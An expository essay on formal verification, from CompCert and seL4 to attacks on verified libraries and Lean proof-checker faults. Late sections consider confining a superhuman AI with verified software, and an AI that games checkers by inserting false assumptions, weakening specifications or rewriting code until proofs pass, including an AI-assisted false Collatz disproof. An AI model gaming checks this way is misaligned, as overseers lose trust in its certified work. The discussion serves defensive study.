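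The blog post *Trust, But Verify* reports that Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later ran two million more random programs through CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 and found no wrong code. GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, did almost as well with their optimisers switched off, and the only error was in GCC. CompCert was already optimising, and Regehr expected the other two to miscompile a few programs in a million once they did the same. Leroy replied that Csmith had also exposed cases that CompCert did not handle, where it stopped with an internal error, which the theorem permits but is still a nuisance.

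Ordinary compilers still have such faults. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports that random testing found 25 miscompilation bugs in the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains.

### What people still have to trust

In 2009, Leroy listed what remained in the trusted base: the formal semantics of C and of the assembly language, the unverified parts of the compiler and its toolchain, the software that turns Coq code into a running program, and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq and considered the semantics perhaps the most delicate part.

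Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's known bugs more than a decade later. None came from the verified parts, the conversion of Coq code, or the interface to unproved search code. A few were in the front end, but most were in the last stage of the compiler, where unproved code expands and prints assembly instructions. In one variant of CompCert, this code printed "and" where the proved part had chosen "nand", which gives the opposite result. Another bug, in the code for copying blocks of memory, silently produced wrong programs on four processor families. Monniaux and Boulmé complain that academics put much of their effort into removing Coq's conversion step from the trusted base, when systematic tests of the printing code would probably do more good.

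They also found faults that had done no harm yet. Some operations temporarily use spare registers, and the specification has to list every register they overwrite. On three processor families, these lists were incomplete. The compiler happened not to keep anything important in the unlisted registers, so no wrong code resulted. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation that relied on one of them, written a correctness proof that the proof checker accepted, and released a compiler that produced broken programs.

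The seL4 team avoided CompCert partly because of this kind of risk. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser's explanation that the two projects use different logics and might not define C's meaning in exactly the same way. If the definitions differ, the two proofs together might not guarantee that the compiled code is correct, even if each proof is correct.

### Reactors, aircraft and a port by coding agents

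Industry uses CompCert mainly where regulators require strong evidence. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified it for a nuclear energy project in 2017, according to *Formally verified compilation* by AbsInt, which sells CompCert. The proof doesn't cover assembling and linking, so AbsInt offers a separate tool that compares the executable with the compiler's assembly code. In early 2026, CompCert gained approval for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that proofs about source code can now replace some tests of the compiled code.

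*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the company Framatome uses CompCert for reactor protection systems. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, such as adders and switches, and a program turns the diagram into C code. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that the C code contains the same blocks and connections as the diagram, and that it runs each block before any that need its output within the same cycle. CompCert then compiles the C code.

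Berard and Kreckel also improved how the compiler handles memory copies, where Monniaux and Boulmé had found a silent bug. An unproved procedure looks for copies to merge, and a proved checker verifies the result. They also moved most of the remaining translation from unproved code into a proved pass. Together, these changes made the compiled code faster and reduced the amount of compiler code that must be trusted without proof. Framatome has not yet added them to its toolchain. Berard and Kreckel don't expect engineers to stop testing complete systems, even with a proved compiler.

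Such proofs are starting to take less human work here too. Chlipala (2026), in *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs*, describes a tool that can prove compilers for certain new languages correct without human guidance. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents translated CompCert into Lean, another proof assistant, in six weeks. The theorem about the new compiler relies on definitions of C and assembly that were also translated, so people still had to check those definitions against the originals. The two compilers' results differed in 37 of 22,062 test records. Two of these differences involved undefined behaviour, and the other 35 came from mixing code from CompCert and GCC, which pass some data between functions differently.

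### Why "preserve the meaning" does not carry over to AI

*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes compilers as "complicated programs with a simple specification". The specification is simple because the source and target languages already had meanings that could be written down. Writing them down still took work, and CompCert's co-developer Sandrine Blazy, in an interview with the European software conference ETAPS, names a realistic semantics for C as one of the project's first challenges. But the team could start from a published standard and the processor makers' manuals, and the definition of CompCert's source language came to only about 1,100 lines. Anyone who suspects an error in that definition can check it against the standard.

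Nothing like the C standard exists for what people want from an AI. If a hospital manager asks an AI to reduce waiting times, hiring nurses would count and turning patients away presumably would not. Nobody has written down the full set of acceptable behaviours, and the manager probably couldn't. The C standard leaves awkward cases undefined, and CompCert's guarantee does not cover them. If a theorem about an AI excluded every unclear request in the same way, it would leave out most of the requests that matter.

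Compiler developers also have an easier job than AI developers because somebody else decides what the program is for. CompCert will translate malicious software as faithfully as flight software, and it would be a worse compiler if it didn't. People want more than faithfulness from an AI that chooses its own actions, including some judgement about whether a request is a good idea.

A missing specification can sometimes be reconstructed. Python has no precise written definition, and in practice the language is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents write a formal copy of parts of that program and test each piece against the original on tens of thousands of inputs. The method suits CPython because the program can be run on any number of inputs and its behaviour is correct by definition. Human judgements would be a less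 reliable reference for a similar attempt with AI, because people disagree with each other, change their minds, and often can't judge a plan they don't understand. Their judgements would be least reliable on the tasks where the AI outperformed them.

Register allocation looks like a better model for superhuman AI, because its guarantee holds however clever the search is. If a hostile superintelligence did the colouring and could do nothing else, the worst result would be slow code or a failed compilation, because every colouring that passes the check preserves the program's observable behaviour. Leroy could prove this from three short conditions. For a plan to run a company or cure a disease, people could check some requirements, such as a budget or a list of forbidden actions, but many plans would pass, some of them disastrous, and the AI would choose among them.

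## Attempts to break verified programs

The Csmith programs that failed to break CompCert's proved passes were random rather than aimed at a compiler's likely weak points. An AI system that looks for bugs can read the code, decide where to look and write its own testing tools. In 2026, people began to try such systems on verified software, and a security researcher audited two cryptographic libraries whose developers had proved parts of them correct.

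### A blind test of a proved compression library

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents built their own version of it, lean-zip, in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. They also proved theorems about it. One of the main ones covers every piece of data smaller than a gigabyte:

- Compressing the data at any level, and then decompressing the result, gives back the original data.

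The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attack on lean-zip. The attacker was another AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude. The programmer who set up the test first deleted the theorems, specifications and documentation, because an agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early.

The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, with tools that expose hidden memory errors. It also wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on flaws previously found in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the verified code. The agent still did not know about the proofs when it rated the code among the most memory-safe it had analysed.

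It found two faults elsewhere. The Lean runtime's function for allocating array memory had a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then, and the runtime is in the trusted base of every Lean program, including those with complete proofs. The other fault was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives, which used a size stated in the file without checking it, so a bad file could make the program run out of memory and stop. Nobody had stated or proved any theorem about the parser.

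The theorem about compression and decompression does not fully explain the clean result. It concerns data that lean-zip has compressed, whereas fuzzers mostly supply damaged files. For those files, much of the protection came from Lean itself, which rules out many kinds of memory error in any program written in the language. The testing tools also look for crashes and memory errors, so they would rarely detect a wrong answer. A program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so lean-zip needs its further proofs about the compression format.

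### Thirteen flaws in two cryptographic libraries

The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, a library of encryption and signature methods, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Signal depends on hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, eleven of them new.

Nine of the bugs were in code without proofs. One mixed up the order of bytes on some processors and caused decryption failures in Signal. Another was a missing check on incoming keys, and a third could make the program reuse a number that must never repeat. Two more were in the code that verifies signatures under ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers. In one of these, the code compared a value with a limit about twice as large as it should have been, so the check could never reject anything.

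*Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, shows that Cryspen had marked 27 ML-DSA modules for full verification, mostly arithmetic and data encoding. Both signature flaws were in the code that combined these modules to create keys, sign messages and check signatures, which the verification did not cover. Cryspen fixed the flaws in March 2026 and credited the discoverer.

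The other four flaws were in specifications and proofs that were supposed to be inside the boundary. Three concerned ML-KEM, a standard by which two parties agree on a secret key. ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a shrunken number y, the standard multiplies it by 3,329/2<sup>d</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs do this by adding half the divisor before they divide and round down:

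- expanded value = (3,329 × y + 2<sup>d−1</sup>) / 2<sup>d</sup>, rounded down

Cryspen's formal specification added 1,664 where the standard adds 2<sup>d−1</sup>. The constant 1,664 is correct for the shrinking step, which divides by 3,329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. When d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. A second specification left out a conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. The third flaw was a lemma, a small theorem used in a larger proof, stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit.

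Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reports that the running program was correct in both cases where the specification was wrong. A sound proof that the two matched was therefore impossible, and attempting one would have exposed the mistake. Nobody attempted one, because Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant modules by default without checking their proofs. The false lemma survived for the same reason, although the project's status table listed its module as fully verified. These three cases are evidence about what happens when nobody runs the proof checker, but they provide little evidence about the reliability of checked proofs.

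### Cryspen's reply and the record of HACL*

Cryspen's chief research scientist answered the first findings on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that the known flaws were in unverified parts such as wrappers and fallback code for particular processors. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM errors in response.

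The two sides mean different things by "verified code". Bhargavan's statement holds if it refers to the code that runs, because none of the four errors made a proved program behave incorrectly. Kobeissi's complaint about the assurance users received also holds, because anyone who relied on the status table relied on proofs that nobody had checked. Bhargavan concedes part of this by promising more precise documentation, and points out that libcrux is a young library still in pre-release.

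They also quarrelled about how Kobeissi disclosed the flaws. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them. Cryspen's advisory, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of the problems it fixed. Symbolic Software also has an interest in the dispute, because it released a rival to hpke-rs in May.

Bhargavan's best evidence comes from HACL\*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of proved code in F\*, a programming language designed for proofs, and generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from it. Another 1,800 lines of C support code have no proof. Over nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the support code, for example in how it ordered bytes on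 unusual processors, even though it is little more than 1% of the size of the generated code. This is a developer's account of the project, but it agrees with what outsiders found in CompCert and lean-zip.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The projects differed in whether they documented the scope of each proof and whether their automatic checks actually ran the proofs after each change.

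### Faults that a valid proof leaves in place

A program can contain a serious fault even after a sound checker has accepted its proof. The simplest case is when the program and its specification share a mistake. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, including an encryption method called FrodoKEM. One routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The agents completed every proof, and the smallest version also passed its tests. The error was discovered only when the larger versions failed to reproduce published answers.

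*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that if engineers draw the line between trusted and untrusted components in the wrong place and write it into the specification, the proof will be correct but the design will still be wrong. Someone whose proof keeps failing may also be tempted to weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, which can look like ordinary engineering judgement.

A specification can also be correct but cover too little. When Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove properties of 123 open-source libraries, they used the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses instead of writing new specifications. A fuzz harness is a short program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to a library. Claude had to prove that each harness would never crash on an input smaller than 64 megabytes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of this approach with an invented library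 that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it.

The invented harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof that it never crashes is valid. But the reading function compares each request with the total length of the stream instead of the amount remaining. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. Many real programs would trigger this bug, because reading in pieces is normal. The seL4 theorem has no such gap, because it covers every sequence of calls with any arguments. Lim and colleagues want harnesses that turn their input into any permitted sequence of calls, and have published such harnesses for 29 libraries. These harnesses are harder to verify, because the proof must cover sequences of any length.

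Axioms, which the proof checker accepts without proof, are another weak point. Developers use them to describe things like processor instructions. The fourth error inside Cryspen's boundary involved a function that was meant to multiply two numbers, x and y, but was defined to multiply x by itself. The developers had also written axioms stating that the function behaved like ordinary multiplication, so that multiplying anything by zero gives zero. For x = 3 and y = 0, the definition gives 9 and the axioms give 0. Any statement follows from a contradiction like this, including the statement that a broken program is correct.

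The contradiction went unnoticed because the developers had hidden the definition from the automatic solver and given it only the axioms. Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code. That seems too strong while the definition stays hidden, because the axioms describe ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does, and correcting one word would make them true of the function too. But the developers did not have this argument in mind when they relied on the axioms, and a later proof could have used the definition.

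Finally, the proof may be about a different program from the one that runs. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust programs into F\*, where developers prove properties of the translated program. The translation process has 35 phases and has not been proved correct. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) wrote five small cryptographic programs to show how the original and translated versions could behave differently.

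One of them uses arithmetic that can overflow. An 8-bit number can't exceed 255, so 250 + 10 doesn't fit. In the F\* version, the program stops with an error, and the developer can prove that it either gives the right answer or stops. Rust programs also stop while developers are testing them, but in the usual settings for released software, the sum silently wraps around to 4 and the program continues. The theorem about the F\* version is true, but it doesn't hold for the released program, which can continue with a wrong answer.

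In another example, the F\* version specifies only that rotating the bits of a 32-bit number gives another 32-bit number, not which one, so the solver would accept a cipher that rotated by the wrong amounts. A third example uses a command that lets a programmer insert an assumption. The command has no effect on the Rust program, but F\* treats the assumption as an axiom, and a false assumption makes every later claim in that function provable.

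Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that these three programs passed the full F\* check. The other two, which involved loops, failed because of an unrelated limitation in F\*, and projects that use hax normally accept such modules without a full check. All five were demonstrations, so they show what could go wrong, not flaws in Cryspen's products. Symbolic Software also confirmed that hax does verify simpler code, such as loops with a fixed number of passes. Researchers have also found translation faults in the compiler for Dafny, another language with built-in proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that when such a compiler silently produces wrong code, neither code review nor the proof will catch it.

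### What AI finds in software without proofs

The clean result for lean-zip is meaningful because AI systems have found many vulnerabilities in other software. Experts have examined OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses, for decades. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that the company AISLE's AI system found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in three months: three of four in September 2025, all twelve in January 2026 and five of seven in April. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers for at least part of the January batch. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

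OpenSSL's 23 vulnerabilities in about six months and HACL\*'s nine good years differ partly because the two libraries do different jobs. One of OpenSSL's January flaws was in code that reads a file format for storing keys, and one from April was in code that looks up a server's credentials. HACL\* mostly contains the mathematical core of cryptography and leaves that sort of work to other software. Lean-zip also failed when reading untrusted files. No experiment has separated the effect of these different jobs from the effect of proof.

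Software without proofs can also hold up well. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, it found about twenty bugs but only one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, as curl's maintainer reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a large effort to prove parts of Rust's basic library free of memory errors. The effort found some wrong documentation and some incorrect results, but no new memory-safety vulnerability. The earlier testing had evidently worked, but it had only given good reason to expect no such errors. For the functions that were finished, the proofs rule them out on every input within the proofs' scope.

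Trying to prove software correct also exposes bugs that good search methods miss. The 123 libraries in the Anthropic and Theorem project already had fuzz harnesses, yet attempts to prove 239 of these harnesses safe exposed hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by the blockchain company Category Labs, reports that formal verification exposed bugs in the company's software that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed in a review at a high effort setting.

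### What a failed attack can show

Fuzzing results can seem close to proof when the number of runs is large. Suppose that each of the 105.8 million runs on lean-zip had been an independent sample of the inputs it would meet in ordinary use, and that a fraction p of those inputs caused a memory fault. The chance of seeing no fault in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to about 5% when p is 3/n, or roughly one in 35 million here. Odds like that could reasonably reassure an ordinary user.

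Attackers differ from ordinary users because they need only one bad input. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte files, so even a fuzzer that never repeated itself could have tried no more than 2.5% of them. In practice, fuzzers use feedback about which inputs reach new parts of the code. This makes them far better than blind sampling, but it also means that the calculation about ordinary use no longer applies. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) argues that fuzzing provides assurance only if the software, once in use, never reaches a state that it did not reach during fuzzing. For any program of reasonable size, that assumption is almost certainly false.

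A proof is a deductive argument about a model of a system, so it can't by itself establish the empirical claim that the real system is secure. If someone breaks into a verified system, a sound proof remains true of the model, and the break-in shows that the model or one of the assumptions was wrong. Attacks on verified software, like those on Boeing's helicopter, therefore test the assumptions.

In November 2012, the seL4 team completed its proof of confidentiality. The team warned in its paper that the theorem might still hold even if one program could pass data to another through a processor register that the kernel never used and did not clear. Within a month of the team writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the same type of processor for which the team had verified seL4. The model of the processor used in the proof had left out the relevant hardware because the kernel did not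 use it. Researchers knew from the warning what to look for, and they then began to search a detailed model of the processor systematically for other cases.

Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, one of the leaders of the seL4 proof, who told readers in 2009 that anyone who wanted to attack the kernel would have to look at the proof's assumptions. They say that proof helps security largely by taking thousands of lines of code out of consideration, so that reviewers can spend their time on what remains. But what remains can be hard to read. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. Murray and van Oorschot also know of no way to measure how much a proof is still worth when one assumption on a long list turns out to be false.

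### What a stronger searcher gains

Suppose a proof establishes that a system has some property whenever assumptions A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub> are true. As the seL4 case showed, an attacker of any intelligence can break the property only through a false assumption, so the chance of failure is never greater than the chance that at least one assumption is false:

- P(the property fails) ≤ P(at least one of A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub> is false)

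A weak attacker's chance of breaking a verified program may be far lower than the chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false, because the attacker overlooks false assumptions or can't exploit them. A stronger attacker closes this gap, but its chance of success can't exceed the chance that an assumption is false. For software without a proof, the only limit is the chance that the code contains an exploitable mistake, which is close to 100% for a large program.

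Proof is therefore unusual among defences against a superhuman AI, because a true theorem holds however capable the attacker is. Evidence from failed attacks loses value as attackers improve, since a flaw that Claude missed in 19 hours might be obvious to a better system. But the protection a proof gives depends on its assumptions, and people have usually judged these by asking whether any known attacker could exploit them. Against a superhuman AI, they would have to ask whether the assumptions are true. Some can't easily be settled, such as the belief that a certain mathematical problem is hard, on which most ciphers rely.

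A stronger AI might also write the proofs. A careful programmer can safely use the hax command that inserts assumptions, but a system that aimed only to make the checker accept its work could misuse it. Anthropic and Theorem anticipated a related problem. When Claude found a genuine bug, it could change the library before proving it safe, and it might have changed the program so much that the program could no longer crash or do anything useful. They therefore penalised changes, gave credit for proofs of which inputs each change affected, and kept a record for people to audit.

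*After Cheap Discovery* recommends that organisations review every change to a specification as carefully as a change to security-critical code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) offers some support for this. In that study, AI agents built formally verified checkers for the output of other software, and independent reviewers then found defects in the specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed. One defect let a spurious proof through because two trusted components read the same text differently. But reviewers can miss the same defects as the agents or people whose work they review, especially if both are similar AI systems.

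Defenders can run the same searches. The agent that attacked lean-zip found the flaw in the Lean runtime in less than a day, and a fix will protect every Lean program that allocates arrays. Developers can also permanently remove an assumption by proving the parser correct or replacing an axiom with a definition. They have no comparable way to complete the list of assumptions about hardware, where the channel Lyons found depended on a feature that nobody had thought to include in the model. People trying to confine a superhuman AI with verified software would need to use weaker systems to find the false assumptions before the AI did.

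## Proof checkers that certify answers their makers could not find

CompCert's register allocator pairs an unproved search with a proved checker, so the guarantee does not depend on how good the search is. Mathematicians use the same method for questions they could not answer themselves. Because finding those answers takes skill, these cases are closer to superhuman AI than the seL4 kernel or CompCert is.

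### Two steps to a contradiction

A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Each condition, called a clause, lists alternatives of which at least one must hold. Here are three clauses about two statements, x and y, each either true or false:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x

When a solver finds a choice that satisfies every clause, it can print the choice, and anyone can check it by substitution. When no choice works, the solver has to supply a proof of that instead. The basic rule for such proofs is resolution: from "A or v" and "B or not v", conclude "A or B". The rule is safe because v is either true or false. If v is false, the first clause forces A, and if v is true, the second forces B. Two steps are enough for the example:

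4. From clauses 1 and 2, conclude x.
5. From clauses 3 and 4, conclude a clause with no alternatives left, which nothing can satisfy.

For each step, the checker looks up the two earlier clauses and confirms that one contains a statement and the other its opposite, and that the new clause lists what remains. Any choice that satisfied the original clauses would also satisfy everything derived from them, including the empty clause. Nothing satisfies the empty clause, so no choice satisfies the original clauses.

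The checker uses only the steps in the solver's proof, regardless of how the solver found them. A programmer can write such a checker in a page or so of code.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for determining whether someone can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825.

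They turned the question into clauses by letting x<sub>n</sub> mean "n is red". Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, these are "x<sub>3</sub> or x<sub>4</sub> or x<sub>5</sub>", which stops all three from being blue, and "not x<sub>3</sub> or not x<sub>4</sub> or not x<sub>5</sub>", which stops them all from being red.

The certificate for 7,824 is a colouring. For 7,825, the proof has to exclude more than 10<sup>2355</sup> colourings. The solver split the problem into about a million cases and ran on 800 processor cores for about two days. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. The team checked it with a separate program and published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the proof and check it again.

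The proof uses one kind of step that resolution does not allow. Swapping red and blue turns any valid colouring into another, so the solver can fix the colour of one number without changing whether a valid colouring exists. The clauses do not imply that choice of colour, so the checker must also accept steps that only preserve the existence of a solution.

Readers still had to trust the checker and the translation into clauses. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later used the proof assistant Coq to address both. They stated the colouring problem in Coq, proved that the clauses represent it correctly and that fixing a colour is harmless, and built a checker that they also proved correct. A sceptic now has to trust Coq, the machinery that runs the checker, and a short definition of the problem. The proof can guarantee that the limit is 7,825 without explaining why.

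### Theorems that AI found in 2026

Proof assistants such as Lean can express most of mathematics, while SAT solvers handle only questions that reduce to clauses. A person or an AI writes a proof as a script, Lean expands it into a record of every logical step, and Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, checks this record.

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere (the four-dimensional analogue of a sphere's surface) is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces have the same topology if some one-to-one correspondence between their points is continuous in both directions, and they are smoothly equivalent if some such correspondence is also smooth in both directions. The function y = x³ is continuous in both directions but not smooth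 in both, because its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero. Proving that a space is a counterexample requires ruling out every smooth correspondence between it and the sphere.

The Lean proof establishes that one such counterexample exists. It does not follow the lead paper's argument, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The lead paper distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere with Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof uses a nonabelian monopole count. The Lean theorem does not cover the papers' claim that there are infinitely many of these exotic spheres, so readers depend on the written arguments for that result.

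Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counts 327,902 lines in the Lean files it scanned and reports no gaps or added axioms in the proof. Very few of those lines matter to someone who only wants to know what the model proved. The final statement negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and relies on Mathlib's definitions of spaces, spheres and smooth equivalence. A strange definition deep inside the proof would not invalidate the result, because the checker has confirmed that the conclusion follows.

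A month earlier, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers can't use exponentially fewer reads of the input than ordinary computers. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

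During the year, OpenAI changed how it checked such results. In May, one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often a single distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI sent the proof privately to mathematicians, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper. plby has since published a Lean proof in *Erdos90*. In August, OpenAI released ten more results together with Lean proofs. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), noze points out that someone checking what these results establish has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

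In these cases, the models found the arguments, but people had posed the questions, often decades earlier, and had built Lean and the core definitions in Mathlib. People also have to judge whether the formal statement matches the question. noze lists other things to look for in the code: extra axioms, steps marked `sorry` (Lean's word for a gap), and steps that rely on the compiler instead of the proof checker. These shortcuts are easy to find because a Lean command lists every axiom behind a theorem. It is harder to detect a flaw in the checker or a theorem that differs from what people meant.

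### A false proof that passed the checker

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a repository with a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no gaps and that the proof checker Lean accepted. The proof was invalid because it exploited a fault in the checker itself, as Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

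The fault concerned inductive types, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their values. When one such type appears inside the definition of another, Lean's checker creates an auxiliary type. If the inner type had a parameter that none of its values used, the checker dropped that parameter from the auxiliary type before checking it. An author could therefore supply a meaningless expression for that parameter and use it to derive a contradiction. As with the contradiction in Cryspen's library, someone could have used this one to "prove" any theorem.

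Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, but the false proof bypassed it using metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions straight to the checker. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict metaprogramming. A dishonest author could also write the compiled files directly, so the checker has to reject bad definitions on its own.

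The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. It did not have the same fault, but the week-old version that was used had an unrelated one, and the disproof exploited both. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

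On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the corrected release the same day and warns that the bug worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs whose authors may be dishonest. Six days earlier, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had reported a less serious checker fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then lent the project an AI system specialised in security, which found more mistakes in the checker, all of which nanoda caught.

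In September, the security company Trail of Bits made Lean display a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a fault in a function that splits text strings. The function is outside the checker, in Lean's supporting code, where an AI agent also found a memory fault while attacking lean-zip.

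### More checkers, one of them written by an AI

Lean's developers responded to these faults partly by adding more checkers. Lean now comes with four besides the official one, and a single command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

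The theorem is about con-leche's algorithm, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the program misbehave. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the original algorithm. A false proof would now probably get through only if Lean's compiler or runtime had a fault and Rust's had a matching one.

Using a second checker protects well against accidental errors, but somewhat less well against a deliberate search for a false proof. If two checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults were independent, both would accept it about once in a million times. But whoever designs a false proof can choose one that exploits a fault in each checker, as the Collatz disproof did. Checkers can also share a fault, as when lean4lean had the same bug as the official checker because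 its developers had copied that part of the design.

There is also some circularity, because the official checker verified con-leche's consistency proof. Claude wrote that proof to satisfy the official checker, so a fault in the checker could in principle have let through a false theorem about con-leche. The proof would have had to hit an undiscovered fault, by accident or by design, and Breitner would have had to miss it, which seems unlikely with current models. This argument becomes less reassuring as the author of a proof becomes more capable and less trustworthy.

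The extra checkers also work less well on very large proofs. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But de Moura says the current method for running outside checkers does not scale to one proof repository of more than 50 million lines.

### Theorems that say the wrong thing

A checker with no faults can still certify the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but it is false and therefore unprovable, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

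Mistakes that make a theorem too strong, like this one, usually come to light when the proof fails. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. In a forum post, Lean user Jason Rute (2025) warned that AI-written proofs can look believable when they aren't, sometimes simply because of inconsistent assumptions placed before the theorem. If a theorem begins "let n be a number greater than 3 and less than 2", every conclusion follows, because there is no such n. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested this sort of trick with seven small Lean files, and five of the files seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the tricks altered definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including an independent checker. A file might define its own "+", for example, and only someone who read the definitions could notice.

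Reading the definitions can be a lot of work. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to verify the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

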